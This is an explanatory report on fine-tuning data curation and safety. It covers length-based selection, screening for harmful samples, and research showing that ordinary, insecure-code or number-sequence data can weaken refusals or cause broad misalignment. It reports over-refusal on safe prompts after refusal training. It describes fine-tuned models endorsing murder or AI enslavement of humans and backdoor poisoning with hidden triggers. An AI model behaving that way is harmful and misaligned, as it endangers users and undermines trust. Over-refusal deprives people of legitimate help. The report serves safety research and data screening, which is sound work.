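The benefit of long responses was smaller outside Alpaca. The longest 1,000 samples from WizardLM did worse than the full dataset, and Shen had to raise the number to about 4,200 to reach a score of 1.19. On Alpaca, the benefit also appeared on seven benchmarks with fixed answers, which don't depend on scoring by GPT-4. The model trained on the longest responses averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for one trained on 1,000 random samples and 47.4 for the model before fine-tuning.

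Neither paper supports deleting every short response. A model trained only on very short answers will presumably give very short answers, which do badly on tests with many open-ended requests. The same reasoning does not apply to a dataset in which 4% of the responses are short, and some tasks, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, should have one-word responses.

### Response length is not instruction length

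Both papers vary the length of the response, but the team's check measures the length of the instruction. The two can differ widely. "Write a fairytale" has three words, so Alpaca's program would reject it, yet its response could run to several pages. A request to label a 200-word review has a long prompt and a one-word response. LIMA's wikiHow samples have short prompts and long responses, so they would do very well under a rule based on response length but rather badly under one based on instruction length.

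Shen also found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in about 70% of the instructions in Alpaca's long-response subset. Choosing by response length therefore also changes the mix of tasks, and some of the gain may come from training on more writing tasks when the test requests are open-ended too. People can also state writing tasks in very few words, so a strict minimum instruction length could remove some of the samples that response-length selection favors.

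Instruction length and response length should also be kept separate because the training loss covers only the response tokens, so a longer response gives the model more to learn from directly, while a longer instruction does not. The correlation of 0.73 between length and performance in *From Macro to Micro* was also for responses; for instructions, it was −0.21. These response-length results don't justify setting a minimum instruction length.

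### Good results with shorter instructions

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about instruction length. Its method samples five answers to each instruction from the starting model, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It converts the answers to embeddings and gives the instruction a high score if the embeddings lie far apart and differ in several directions. It then sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring instructions from each to keep the selection varied.

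The instructions it selected averaged 14 tokens, compared with 19 in the full pool. Two older methods, IFD and SuperFiltering, chose long responses to what the paper describes as very short instructions. SelectIT, which relies on the model's own uncertainty, chose short responses.

Li, Wang and colleagues used each method to pick 10,000 samples from each of three pools: Alpaca instructions with GPT-4 responses, WizardLM, and a collection of step-by-step reasoning samples. They fine-tuned two chat models on the selections, repeated every run five times, and tested the resulting models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and programming. The scores below are averages over the three pools. In the paper's text, they don't identify which pool the length figures come from, so the lengths may not hold for all three.

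| Selection | Average instruction | Average response | Llama-3-8B score | Qwen-2.5-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer divergence | 14 tokens | 193 tokens | 49.2 | 66.5 |
| SuperFiltering | very short | 282 tokens | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| IFD | very short | 317 tokens | 47.8 | 64.4 |
| Random | – | – | 44.2 | 63.9 |
| SelectIT | – | 115 tokens | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Full pool | 19 tokens | – | 45.6 | 62.2 |

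The three methods that chose shorter instructions beat random selection in 17 of the 18 combinations of method, pool and model. SelectIT, whose selected examples had short responses, did worse than random selection in all six of its combinations. None of the benchmarks relies on a judge's preference, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain these results.

Why IFD picks short instructions is fairly easy to see from its formula. IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty, and Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, define it as a ratio of two perplexities. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

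$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the response, given the instruction}}{\text{perplexity of the response alone}}$$

A detailed instruction makes its response much easier to predict, so the ratio is low. "Write a fairytale" hardly narrows down which fairytale will follow, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the sample scores as difficult. A method that keeps the samples with the highest ratios therefore tends to select brief, open requests with long responses.

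These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that brevity is itself a defect. They don't prove that shorter instructions are better, because all three methods selected for something other than length, and the instructions they chose were also shorter. Li, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 1,000 samples from several of the selections for how clear and specific the instructions were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The samples chosen by answer divergence averaged 8.64, SuperFiltering's averaged 8.56, and random ones averaged 8.10. The differences are small and come from a single rater, but they are evidence against the assumption that short requests are vague.

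A selection method can also wrongly favor vague requests. If the model gives five unrelated answers to "Fix this", the sample may get a high divergence score because the request is unclear. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a clarity filter. A word count would be a poor way to measure clarity. Jia and colleagues use IFD for a related purpose, discarding any sample with a ratio of 1 or more, because there the instruction makes the response no easier to predict. This can catch a mismatched response to an instruction of any length, though it requires running a model over the whole dataset.

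### Shorter responses, and reasoning data

Longer isn't always better, even for responses. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 5% of the samples in each of several datasets and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. "Longest" in the table means choosing the samples with the longest responses. IterIT, their method, combines IFD with a measure of word variety in the responses and selects samples again before each pass through the data.

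| Dataset | All samples | Longest 5% | IterIT, 5% per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 responses | 53.6 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 60.3 |

Choosing the longest responses was a strong baseline, but IterIT did slightly better with shorter ones, although about two thirds of the samples it chose from Alpaca for each pass were also among the longest 5%. Deita, which rates samples for quality and complexity and avoids near-copies, chose Alpaca samples whose responses were shorter than the dataset's average. Its model still scored 53.5, six points above the model trained on the full dataset, so a selection with shorter responses can help when it is better in other ways.

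The advantage of long responses also shrank with a stronger starting model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, training on the longest 5% of Alpaca beat training on the full dataset by 1.3 points, but with the other two datasets, the longest 5% scored 0.3 and 0.1 points lower than the full set. A 2024 result from Llama-2 and Alpaca may therefore not hold for a team with a newer model and cleaner data.

Reasoning data differs in that the responses include a long record of the steps toward an answer, called a reasoning trace. In *SELECT2REASON*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted 196,000 mathematics samples by trace length and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the longest, middle and shortest 2%, 5% and 10%. On three sets of competition problems, the longest traces consistently gave the best results, and the middle ones beat the shortest. The shortest traces brought little or no improvement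 on one set and made the model worse on the other two.

After fine-tuning on the longest 10% of traces, the model solved 42.5% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on a single attempt, compared with 33.1% for a random 10% and 9.0% before fine-tuning. A program checked the final answers, so again no judge's preference was involved. Selecting by difficulty alone gave 41.0%, and combining difficulty with trace length gave the best result, 43.3%. Because long traces tend to belong to hard problems, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty, but it is good evidence against filling a reasoning dataset with short traces.

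Some of the shortest samples in that pool had an ordinary question, an empty reasoning section and a final answer. A check on instruction length would pass them, but counting the words in the reasoning section would find them.

### What the short-instruction count is good for

None of these five papers tests the rule by removing short instructions and holding everything else fixed. A fair test would compare two versions of one dataset. In the first, the flagged samples would be replaced with others from the same source that have longer instructions, similar tasks and equally long responses. In the second, the same number of randomly chosen samples would be replaced, also matching task and response length. For the hypothetical team, the difference would probably be too small to measure, because the team would replace only 38 of 1,000 samples, and even choosing all 10,000 samples by answer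 divergence instead of at random gained between 2.3 and 6.5 points.

The count is more useful as a way to find broken entries. Some of the 38 may be empty or cut off during export. Others may be requests like "Fix this" whose input is missing, perhaps because a program failed to copy that column. Someone can read all 38 in a few minutes, keep the complete ones, restore the missing text where it still exists and delete the rest. If most are broken in the same way, the team should look for that fault in the longer samples too. Running the same count on the responses is also worthwhile, since an empty or cut-off response does more direct damage than a terse request.

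Counting short instructions does not identify harmful ones. "Bake a cake" and "Make a bomb" both have three words, and a longer version of the second request would pass any minimum length. Deleting short instructions may also remove useful refusals. The training comparisons by length did not test safety either. Zhao and colleagues state that they did not explore it, and all the comparisons measured how well models answered ordinary requests or solved problems. Reducing the count of short instructions from 38 to zero therefore gives a team no new evidence about whether the tuned model will refuse a harmful request.

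## Training experiments with harmful samples left in or filtered out

Flagging harmful samples is worthwhile only if removing them makes the tuned model safer. Researchers test this by adding a known number of openly harmful samples to a dataset, then fine-tuning one copy of a model on the mixture and another on a filtered version. They compare the two models' usefulness on ordinary tasks and their harmful-compliance rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests each model answers instead of refusing. A good experiment also includes a model tuned on a dataset with no harmful samples, which shows the most that filtering could achieve. It should also include one tuned on the mixture with as many samples removed at random as the filter removed, because a smaller dataset may do less damage whatever it contains.

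### Harm rises while usefulness stays the same

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) drew datasets of 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, with 10% to 30% of the pairs harmful, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on each. A classifier judged the models' answers to BeaverTails test questions. To measure usefulness, they compared the models' answers to harmless questions with reference answers, using ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a trained model that scores how closely two texts agree.

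| Harmful samples in 3,000 | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, random removal | Harmful answers, filter | BLEURT, no filter | BLEURT, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% | 0.508 | 0.516 |
| 450 | 37.3% | 35.1% | 27.8% | 0.507 | 0.498 |
| 600 | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% | 0.505 | 0.511 |
| 750 | 39.9% | 37.9% | 28.8% | 0.506 | 0.512 |
| 900 | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% | 0.504 | 0.526 |

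Without a filter, tripling the number of harmful samples raised the share of harmful answers by 5.7 points, while the usefulness score fell by 0.004. A usefulness benchmark can't detect this increase because it contains only requests the model should answer, so a model that answers everything can get the same perfect score as one that refuses harmful requests.

Yang, Tao and colleagues, whose test of moderation tools gave the 74% recall figure, found the same pattern in training runs with much larger datasets. Adding 1,500 harmful samples to a dataset for writing database queries barely changed the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2B, which was 80.8% with them and 80.9% without, but raised its harmful-compliance rate from 4.5% to 62.0%.

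The exception was a dataset that trains models to detect toxic prompts. Including 1,500 harmful samples cut Gemma's F1 score from 78.7 to 46.1, probably because the task draws on the same ability to recognise harm. With only the 392 harmful samples that GPT-4o had missed, the harmful-compliance rate rose from 3.7% to 39.4% but the F1 score was still 74.4, so even a benchmark closely related to safety can fail to reveal most of the damage.

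### A filter based on the model's activations

The filter that Choi and colleagues designed has no written policy. It runs each sample through the language model and records the model's activations, the internal values it calculates while reading, at the point where the response begins. These values serve as the sample's embedding. The filter subtracts the average embedding of the dataset, finds the direction $v_1$ along which the embeddings $z_i$ vary most, and gives each sample the score

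$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1 \rangle^2$$

Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along one direction. The filter removes every sample whose score exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that harmful samples lie further from the average than harmless ones. Choi and colleagues chose the threshold using 100 labelled samples, so the method still needs some labels. They also tested using several directions, but a single direction separated the samples best.

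The filter is a mediocre classifier. In the dataset with 900 harmful samples, the single-direction version had a recall of 58.9% and a precision of 54.0%. It caught 530 harmful samples, removed about 450 harmless ones, and left 370 harmful samples in a dataset of about 2,000. Even so, the share of harmful answers fell from 40.9% to 29.6%. Removing the same number of samples at random lowered it only to 37.5%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of samples. Prompting Llama-2 to classify each sample and deleting those it labelled harmful had almost no effect (40.5%).

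A model trained after removing all 900 samples labelled harmful still gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on the filter's output. Choi and colleagues conclude that some samples labelled harmless also weaken safety and that their filter catches some of these. Perfect removal of the labelled samples therefore gained only 8.9 points in this experiment. The experiment may understate the value of removing harmful samples from an ordinary dataset, because the harmless pairs in BeaverTails often involve sensitive questions.

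The filter may also work less well on an ordinary dataset. The direction of greatest variation could easily separate harmful samples from harmless ones when 30% are harmful, but when only 1% are, it is more likely to separate programming from prose. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned on 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, which contains an unknown proportion of harmful ones. The share of harmful answers was 18.7% without filtering, 16.3% after random removal and 14.8% with the filter, an advantage of only 1.5 points over random removal.

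### Training on what moderation missed

Yang, Tao and colleagues used five datasets with harmless purposes: writing database queries, writing computer commands, summarising chats, detecting AI-edited abstracts and detecting toxic prompts. They made four versions of each dataset with 0, 100, 500 and 1,500 harmful BeaverTails pairs, and a fifth version with only the 392 harmful pairs that GPT-4o had missed. They fine-tuned five chat models on every version for one pass through the data, then tested each of the 125 resulting models with 700 harmful questions. The table shows harmful-compliance rates, averaged over the five datasets.

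| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | No harmful samples | 100 | 392 missed by GPT-4o | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6% | 4.1% | 35.5% | 36.2% | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 11.9% | 34.8% | 55.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 18.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7% | 15.2% | 40.5% | 48.7% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.4% | 3.7% | 39.9% | 39.1% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
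| Average | 3.7% | 4.7% | 23.9% | 30.8% | 50.1% | 56.8% |

Moderation lowered the harmful-compliance rate in all 25 combinations of model and dataset, which is the best evidence that flagging harmful samples is worth doing. But although GPT-4o removed 74% of the harmful samples, this prevented only half of the increase in harmful compliance. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 56.8% without moderation and to 30.8% with it. Moderation prevented 79% of the increase for Llama-2 7B but only 16% for Mistral.

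Each additional harmful sample tends to do less harm than the ones before it. On average, the first 100 raised the rate of answering harmful questions by 19 points, the next 400 by 26, and the last 1,000 by less than 7. A filter that cuts a dataset from 1,500 harmful samples to 500 therefore removes two thirds of them but barely lowers the rate. Getting down to 100 would require a recall of 93%, and with 100 harmful samples Qwen still answered 40% of the harmful questions.

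The curve may flatten partly because some BeaverTails test questions are mild enough that even a model with no safeguards can answer them harmlessly. When Yang, Tao and colleagues tested the models trained with 1,500 harmful samples on a different set of questions, CatQA, the harmful-compliance rate was above 84% in 24 of the 25 cases.

For Gemma and Qwen, the 392 missed samples had about the same effect as 100 harmful samples chosen at random. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o catches the most explicit samples and misses milder ones. If so, a filter removes a larger share of the harmful effect than of the harmful samples. This would not hold for a classifier that missed one serious type of harm.

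### The number of harmful samples and their share

A screening report usually gives harmful samples as a percentage of the dataset. The five datasets differ enough in size to show that this percentage may be a poor measure of risk. The rates below are averages over the five models.

| Dataset | Harmless samples | Share if 100 are harmful | Rate with none | Rate with 100 | Rate with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
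| Toxic prompts | 5,082 | 1.9% | 3.2% | 22.8% | 56.2% |
| Chat summaries | 14,732 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 35.6% |
| Computer commands | 26,797 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| AI-edited abstracts | 29,790 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| Database queries | 77,577 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 30.0% | 56.4% |

With a hundred harmful samples in each dataset, models trained on the database set complied more often than those trained on the toxic-prompt set, even though the harmful samples made up a fifteen times smaller share of the database set. The datasets also differ in subject and format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and also found that the number of harmful samples mattered far more than their share.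 However, they studied samples that make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears.

Harmless data offers some protection. When Yang, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on 100 harmful samples alone, the average harmful-compliance rate was 41.8%, compared with 23.9% when those samples were mixed into the larger datasets. But a team can't assume that a low percentage of harmful samples is safe. If the harmful samples a filter misses make up 0.5% of a dataset, that is 5 samples in a set of 1,000 but 400 in a set of 80,000, which is about as many as GPT-4o missed here.

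### Ten samples, and newer models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on only ten openly harmful samples. The share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst possible rating from a GPT-4 judge rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2 7B.

In this experiment, the ten harmful samples were the whole training set, and the models went through them five times. People often cite the result as proof that ten bad samples can ruin a dataset, but it doesn't show what ten would do among 990 harmless ones. In the mixed datasets of Yang, Tao and colleagues, even 100 harmful samples hardly affected the Llama-2 models.

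Both of Qi and colleagues' models are now old. Yang, Tao and colleagues repeated their own experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, which had harmful-compliance rates of 5.8%, 8.1% and 2.4% before fine-tuning. With 1,500 harmful samples in the data, the rates rose to between 50.6% and 62.1% on all five datasets, so these models were no more resistant than the older ones. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on data that was half harmful made Qwen and Llama models much more harmful than their safety-trained versions. Because both experiments used so many harmful samples, they don't show whether a newer model would tolerate a few dozen better than an older one.

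These experiments therefore don't cover the hypothetical team's case of 1,000 samples with perhaps five missed harmful ones. Those five may have no measurable effect if the team's model behaves like Llama-2, but the team can be less confident of that if the model behaves like Qwen1.5 or Mistral, which changed greatly with 100 harmful samples. Training also often makes several passes over a small dataset, which would repeat each missed sample several times.

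### Adding refusals to make up for missed samples

Because filters are imperfect, a team could also add samples that pair harmful requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that if about 5% of training samples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. According to Qi and colleagues, that study started from a Llama model with no safety training and mixed the refusals into Alpaca. The study shows that a small share of refusals can teach a model to refuse, but not that refusals cancel out harmful samples.

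Yang, Tao and colleagues tested this more directly by adding one refusal for every harmful sample in the dataset of AI-edited abstracts. In the runs with 1,500 harmful samples, the refusals involved the same kinds of requests as those samples, but in the runs with 500, they came from a different source.

| Starting model | 1,500 harmful | With 1,500 similar refusals | 500 harmful | With 500 different refusals |
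|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 0.1% | 62.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 56.4% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.4% | 14.4% | 45.4% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 7.6% | 57.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 51.3% | 2.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |

These are large improvements, and accuracy on the task hardly changed. Similar refusals lowered the average from 56.2% to 7.3%, not far above the 4.3% for the same dataset without harmful samples. Refusals from a different source left the average at 13.4%, even though there were fewer harmful samples to offset, and Mistral still answered more than a third of the harmful questions. The second case is closer to what a team would face, because a team doesn't know which kinds of harm its filter has missed.

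Qi and colleagues also found that adding refusals to the training data only partly offset the effect of harmful samples. Training on 100 harmful samples alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Adding 10 refusals reduced it to 72.1%, and adding 50 reduced it to 26.4%. Doubling the refusals to 100 lowered it only another 3.4 points, to 23.0%.

Training on refusals may also make the model refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures this on XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of those prompts when trained with 256 plain refusals, 32% with 512, 24% with 1,024 and 16% with 2,048. The extra refusals made the model barely safer, since with 256 it already complied with only 2% to 3% of harmful requests.

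The wording of the added responses made a large difference. When they gave only reasons for not helping, without explicitly refusing, the model answered 71% of the safe prompts with either 256 or 1,024 such samples, and it complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. Responses with both a refusal and reasons did about as badly as plain refusals, at 39% and 36%.

A team that expects to have missed five harmful samples could start by adding a few dozen explanatory responses that cover the types of harm its classifier handles worst. It should add them after screening so that the harm check doesn't delete them. It would then need to test the tuned model on both harmful requests and safe ones that sound dangerous. The refusal runs by Yang, Tao and colleagues measured usefulness only by accuracy at detecting AI-edited abstracts, which can't show whether a model has started refusing harmless questions.

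## Training experiments with data that contain no visible harm

Removing openly harmful samples made the tuned model safer in every combination of model and dataset that Yang, Tao and colleagues tried, but models can also become less safe after training on data with no visible harm. Researchers have fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions, on faulty computer code and on lists of numbers, and some of the models became less safe with each kind of data.

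### Ordinary instructions that weaken refusals

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to filter out entries with malicious prompts or openly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly. They also removed refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot provide guidance". They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on either all the remaining data or 100 samples from it, then gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of answers rated 5. A cruder measure counts answers without a common refusal phrase. All figures for tuned models are averages of five runs.

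| Training data | Harmful-compliance rate | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 0.2% |
| 100 random Alpaca samples | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| 100 Alpaca samples most similar to harmful ones | 71.0% | 94.6% |
| 100 random Dolly samples | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| All of Dolly | 44.8% | 60.7% |
| 100 Dolly samples most similar to harmful ones | 53.3% | 74.4% |
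| 100 openly harmful samples | 65.8% | 95.3% |

The 71.0% figure attracted the most attention because it is higher than the 65.8% for openly harmful samples. The two are almost equal on the cruder measure, so it is safer to say that the selected Alpaca samples did about as much damage as the harmful ones. He and colleagues also tried two ways of measuring similarity, and the table shows the one that worked better on each dataset. The other gave 66.5% for Alpaca and 31.8% for Dolly.

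A team would not choose those 100 samples by accident, so the result for all of Alpaca is more relevant to teams with ordinary datasets. The model complied with none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and about a third of them after one pass through this popular public dataset, from which the researchers had tried to remove everything harmful.

Lists and mathematics were over-represented among the selected samples. He and colleagues therefore drew 100 list requests and 100 mathematical questions at random from Alpaca and trained on each set. The harmful-compliance rate rose to 39.4% with the lists and 56.3% with the mathematics, compared with 13.0% for random samples of all kinds. They also trained on 100 random school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, but its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0% to an average of 41.0%,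 which a test of mathematics alone would not detect.

He and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because a chat model's refusals seem to depend heavily on the first few words of its answer. Training on responses that open with the first item of a list may teach the model to start answering at once instead of starting with "I'm sorry". When they changed only the layout of the responses in a further test, the rate went up, so the subject of the samples can't be the whole cause.

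These percentages may not apply directly to other datasets. Keyword removal can miss harmful entries, which could account for some of the 34.6%, though this is a less likely explanation for the lists and the mathematics. Removing the refusals probably made the data more damaging, because refusals can offset much of the effect of other samples. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points for random Alpaca samples and 17.5 for GSM8K. He et al. found that smaller batches, meaning fewer samples per training step, tended to give higher rates.

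The starting model also matters. He et al. used Llama-2 7B to select the 100 Alpaca samples, then trained other models on the same samples.

| Starting model | 100 random samples | 100 selected samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 71.0% | 58.0 points |
| Llama-2 13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 43.0 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 31.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 15.1 points |

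The selected samples did more damage than random ones in every model, but the difference was almost four times as large in Llama-2 7B as in Gemma. The comparison doesn't include the other models' rates before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of Gemma's 34.2% came from the random samples.

In the experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues, harmless data raised the average harmful-compliance rate by only one point. Most of their datasets taught one narrow task, such as summarising chats. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to carry out almost any kind of request, which may make it more likely to carry out harmful ones. This can't be the full explanation, since GSM8K is narrow too. Ordinary data can weaken refusals, but often it doesn't. The hypothetical team is training a general assistant, so its 1,000 samples are closer to Alpaca than to a set of database queries.

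### Insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects

The models in these experiments became more willing to help with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow fault starts giving harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in a February 2025 preprint and in that year's proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

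Betley and colleagues' main dataset has 6,000 coding requests that don't mention security. Each response consists only of code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful and coherent. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

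Three control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on the same kind of requests with secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code is not enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, with requests that explicitly asked for it (for a lesson on security, for example), also stayed close to normal.

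The last control used the same responses as the original dataset and changed only the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the samples. It is helpful to give a student the vulnerable code they asked for, but not to slip it to someone who asked for working code. A check that reads only the responses would give both datasets the same result, although only the original made the model misaligned.

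The models trained on insecure code also typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, so their harmful-compliance rate could look normal even while they were recommending murder to an unhappy spouse. To catch this, a team would need to ask its tuned model ordinary open-ended questions as well as test it for refusals.

### Replications and limits of emergent misalignment

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its benchmarks, including an increase of 23.1 percentage points in deception. But of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed the effect consistently. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code produced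 emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming.

The evidence is mixed on whether a team could solve the problem by stopping training earlier, although the replication's title implies that too much training is the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that in one of the replication's appendices, early stopping removed the effect from one model but only suppressed its expression in another. Betley and colleagues tracked a Qwen coding model through training and also doubted that stopping early would be a simple fix.

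The share of faulty samples matters more here than it did for openly harmful ones. Betley and colleagues cite *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) for the finding that insecure samples had to make up at least 75% of a mixture to cause the effect. If that holds generally, 14 insecure programs among 1,000 samples would not cause it. The danger would be a dataset in which nearly every sample has the same fault, for example because a single careless supplier wrote them all. But the threshold comes from mixtures with insecure code, and other faults may have a lower one.

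Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. Most datasets in this field are at least partly machine-generated, and the researchers note that incorrect data written by people caused broad misalignment that was strongly correlated with incoherent answers.

### Which of these datasets a harm classifier would flag

Training on narrow datasets other than insecure code can also cause broader misalignment. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misalignment rates of up to 40%. They found the effect in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters.

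Whether screening would catch such a dataset depends on what is wrong with the data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which studies training on statements that contradict what a model already believes, ran two content checks, Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o judge, on several kinds of data. The judge scored each response for harm from 0 to 100 and flagged those that scored 60 or above.

| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by GPT-4o |
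|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| False statements about Brexit | 2.25% | 1.25% |

Both checks catch the bad advice easily. Llama Guard 4 seems to flag samples partly because of their topic, since it also flags nearly half of the prudent financial advice. A team that used it on a dataset for a financial assistant would have to read the flagged samples to find out which ones contain bad advice.

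The set of false statements about Brexit had the highest flag rate of all the false-fact sets, and neither check flagged anything in most of the others. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, training on false facts can still cause misalignment. Harm classifiers aren't designed to detect false statements, though a fact-checker could find them.

The comparison did not include insecure code. A general harm classifier would probably pass most of it, because policies such as Qwen3Guard's have no category for careless programming. A vulnerability scanner would catch more of it.

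Betley and colleagues also built a dataset that contains very little that either kind of tool could use. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and left that instruction out of the training data. GPT-4o models trained on the numbers gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training samples. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so a keyword list could have caught some of them.

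This is fairly reassuring for a team with a small open model. Bad advice, which has misaligned even very small models, is easy for a good classifier to find. Insecure code is harder to find but has had a consistent effect mainly in very large models. The false statements are more worrying because they pass both checks, and no comparable survey shows which models they affect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

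The bad associations of the number sequences may not matter at all. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning* first described this in July 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026).

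The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers take a model, GPT-4.1 nano, and give it a trait by telling it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 number sequences, and a program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and simple punctuation.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, with ten passes through the data.
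4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

Cloud and colleagues then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues to make a misaligned teacher, had it continue number sequences, and discarded any answer that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Almost 10% of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for GPT-4.1 itself and less than 1% for students of teachers trained on secure or educational code.

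Another experiment used solutions to GSM8K problems written by a misaligned teacher model, which are much closer to real fine-tuning data. The researchers removed every solution that had a wrong answer or that GPT-4.1 judged even slightly suspicious. This eliminated 56% of the teacher's solutions, a far stricter screening than most teams would accept. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

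Cloud and colleagues checked whether the text contained clues that the filters had missed. They read the most frequent outputs themselves, prompted a model to look for clues, and put the animal data into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on it. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait, and putting the data in the prompt did not change which animal the model named as its favourite.

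### Why a shared starting model matters

The best evidence that the meaning of the text isn't responsible is that the preference did not reliably pass between a teacher and student that came from different starting models. The only exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and a developer at OpenAI has reportedly said that those two began from the same parameters. If the numbers somehow meant "owl", a student from any model family should be able to learn that. This test used animals, so it is weaker evidence about the misaligned mathematics solutions, which had more room for subtle clues.

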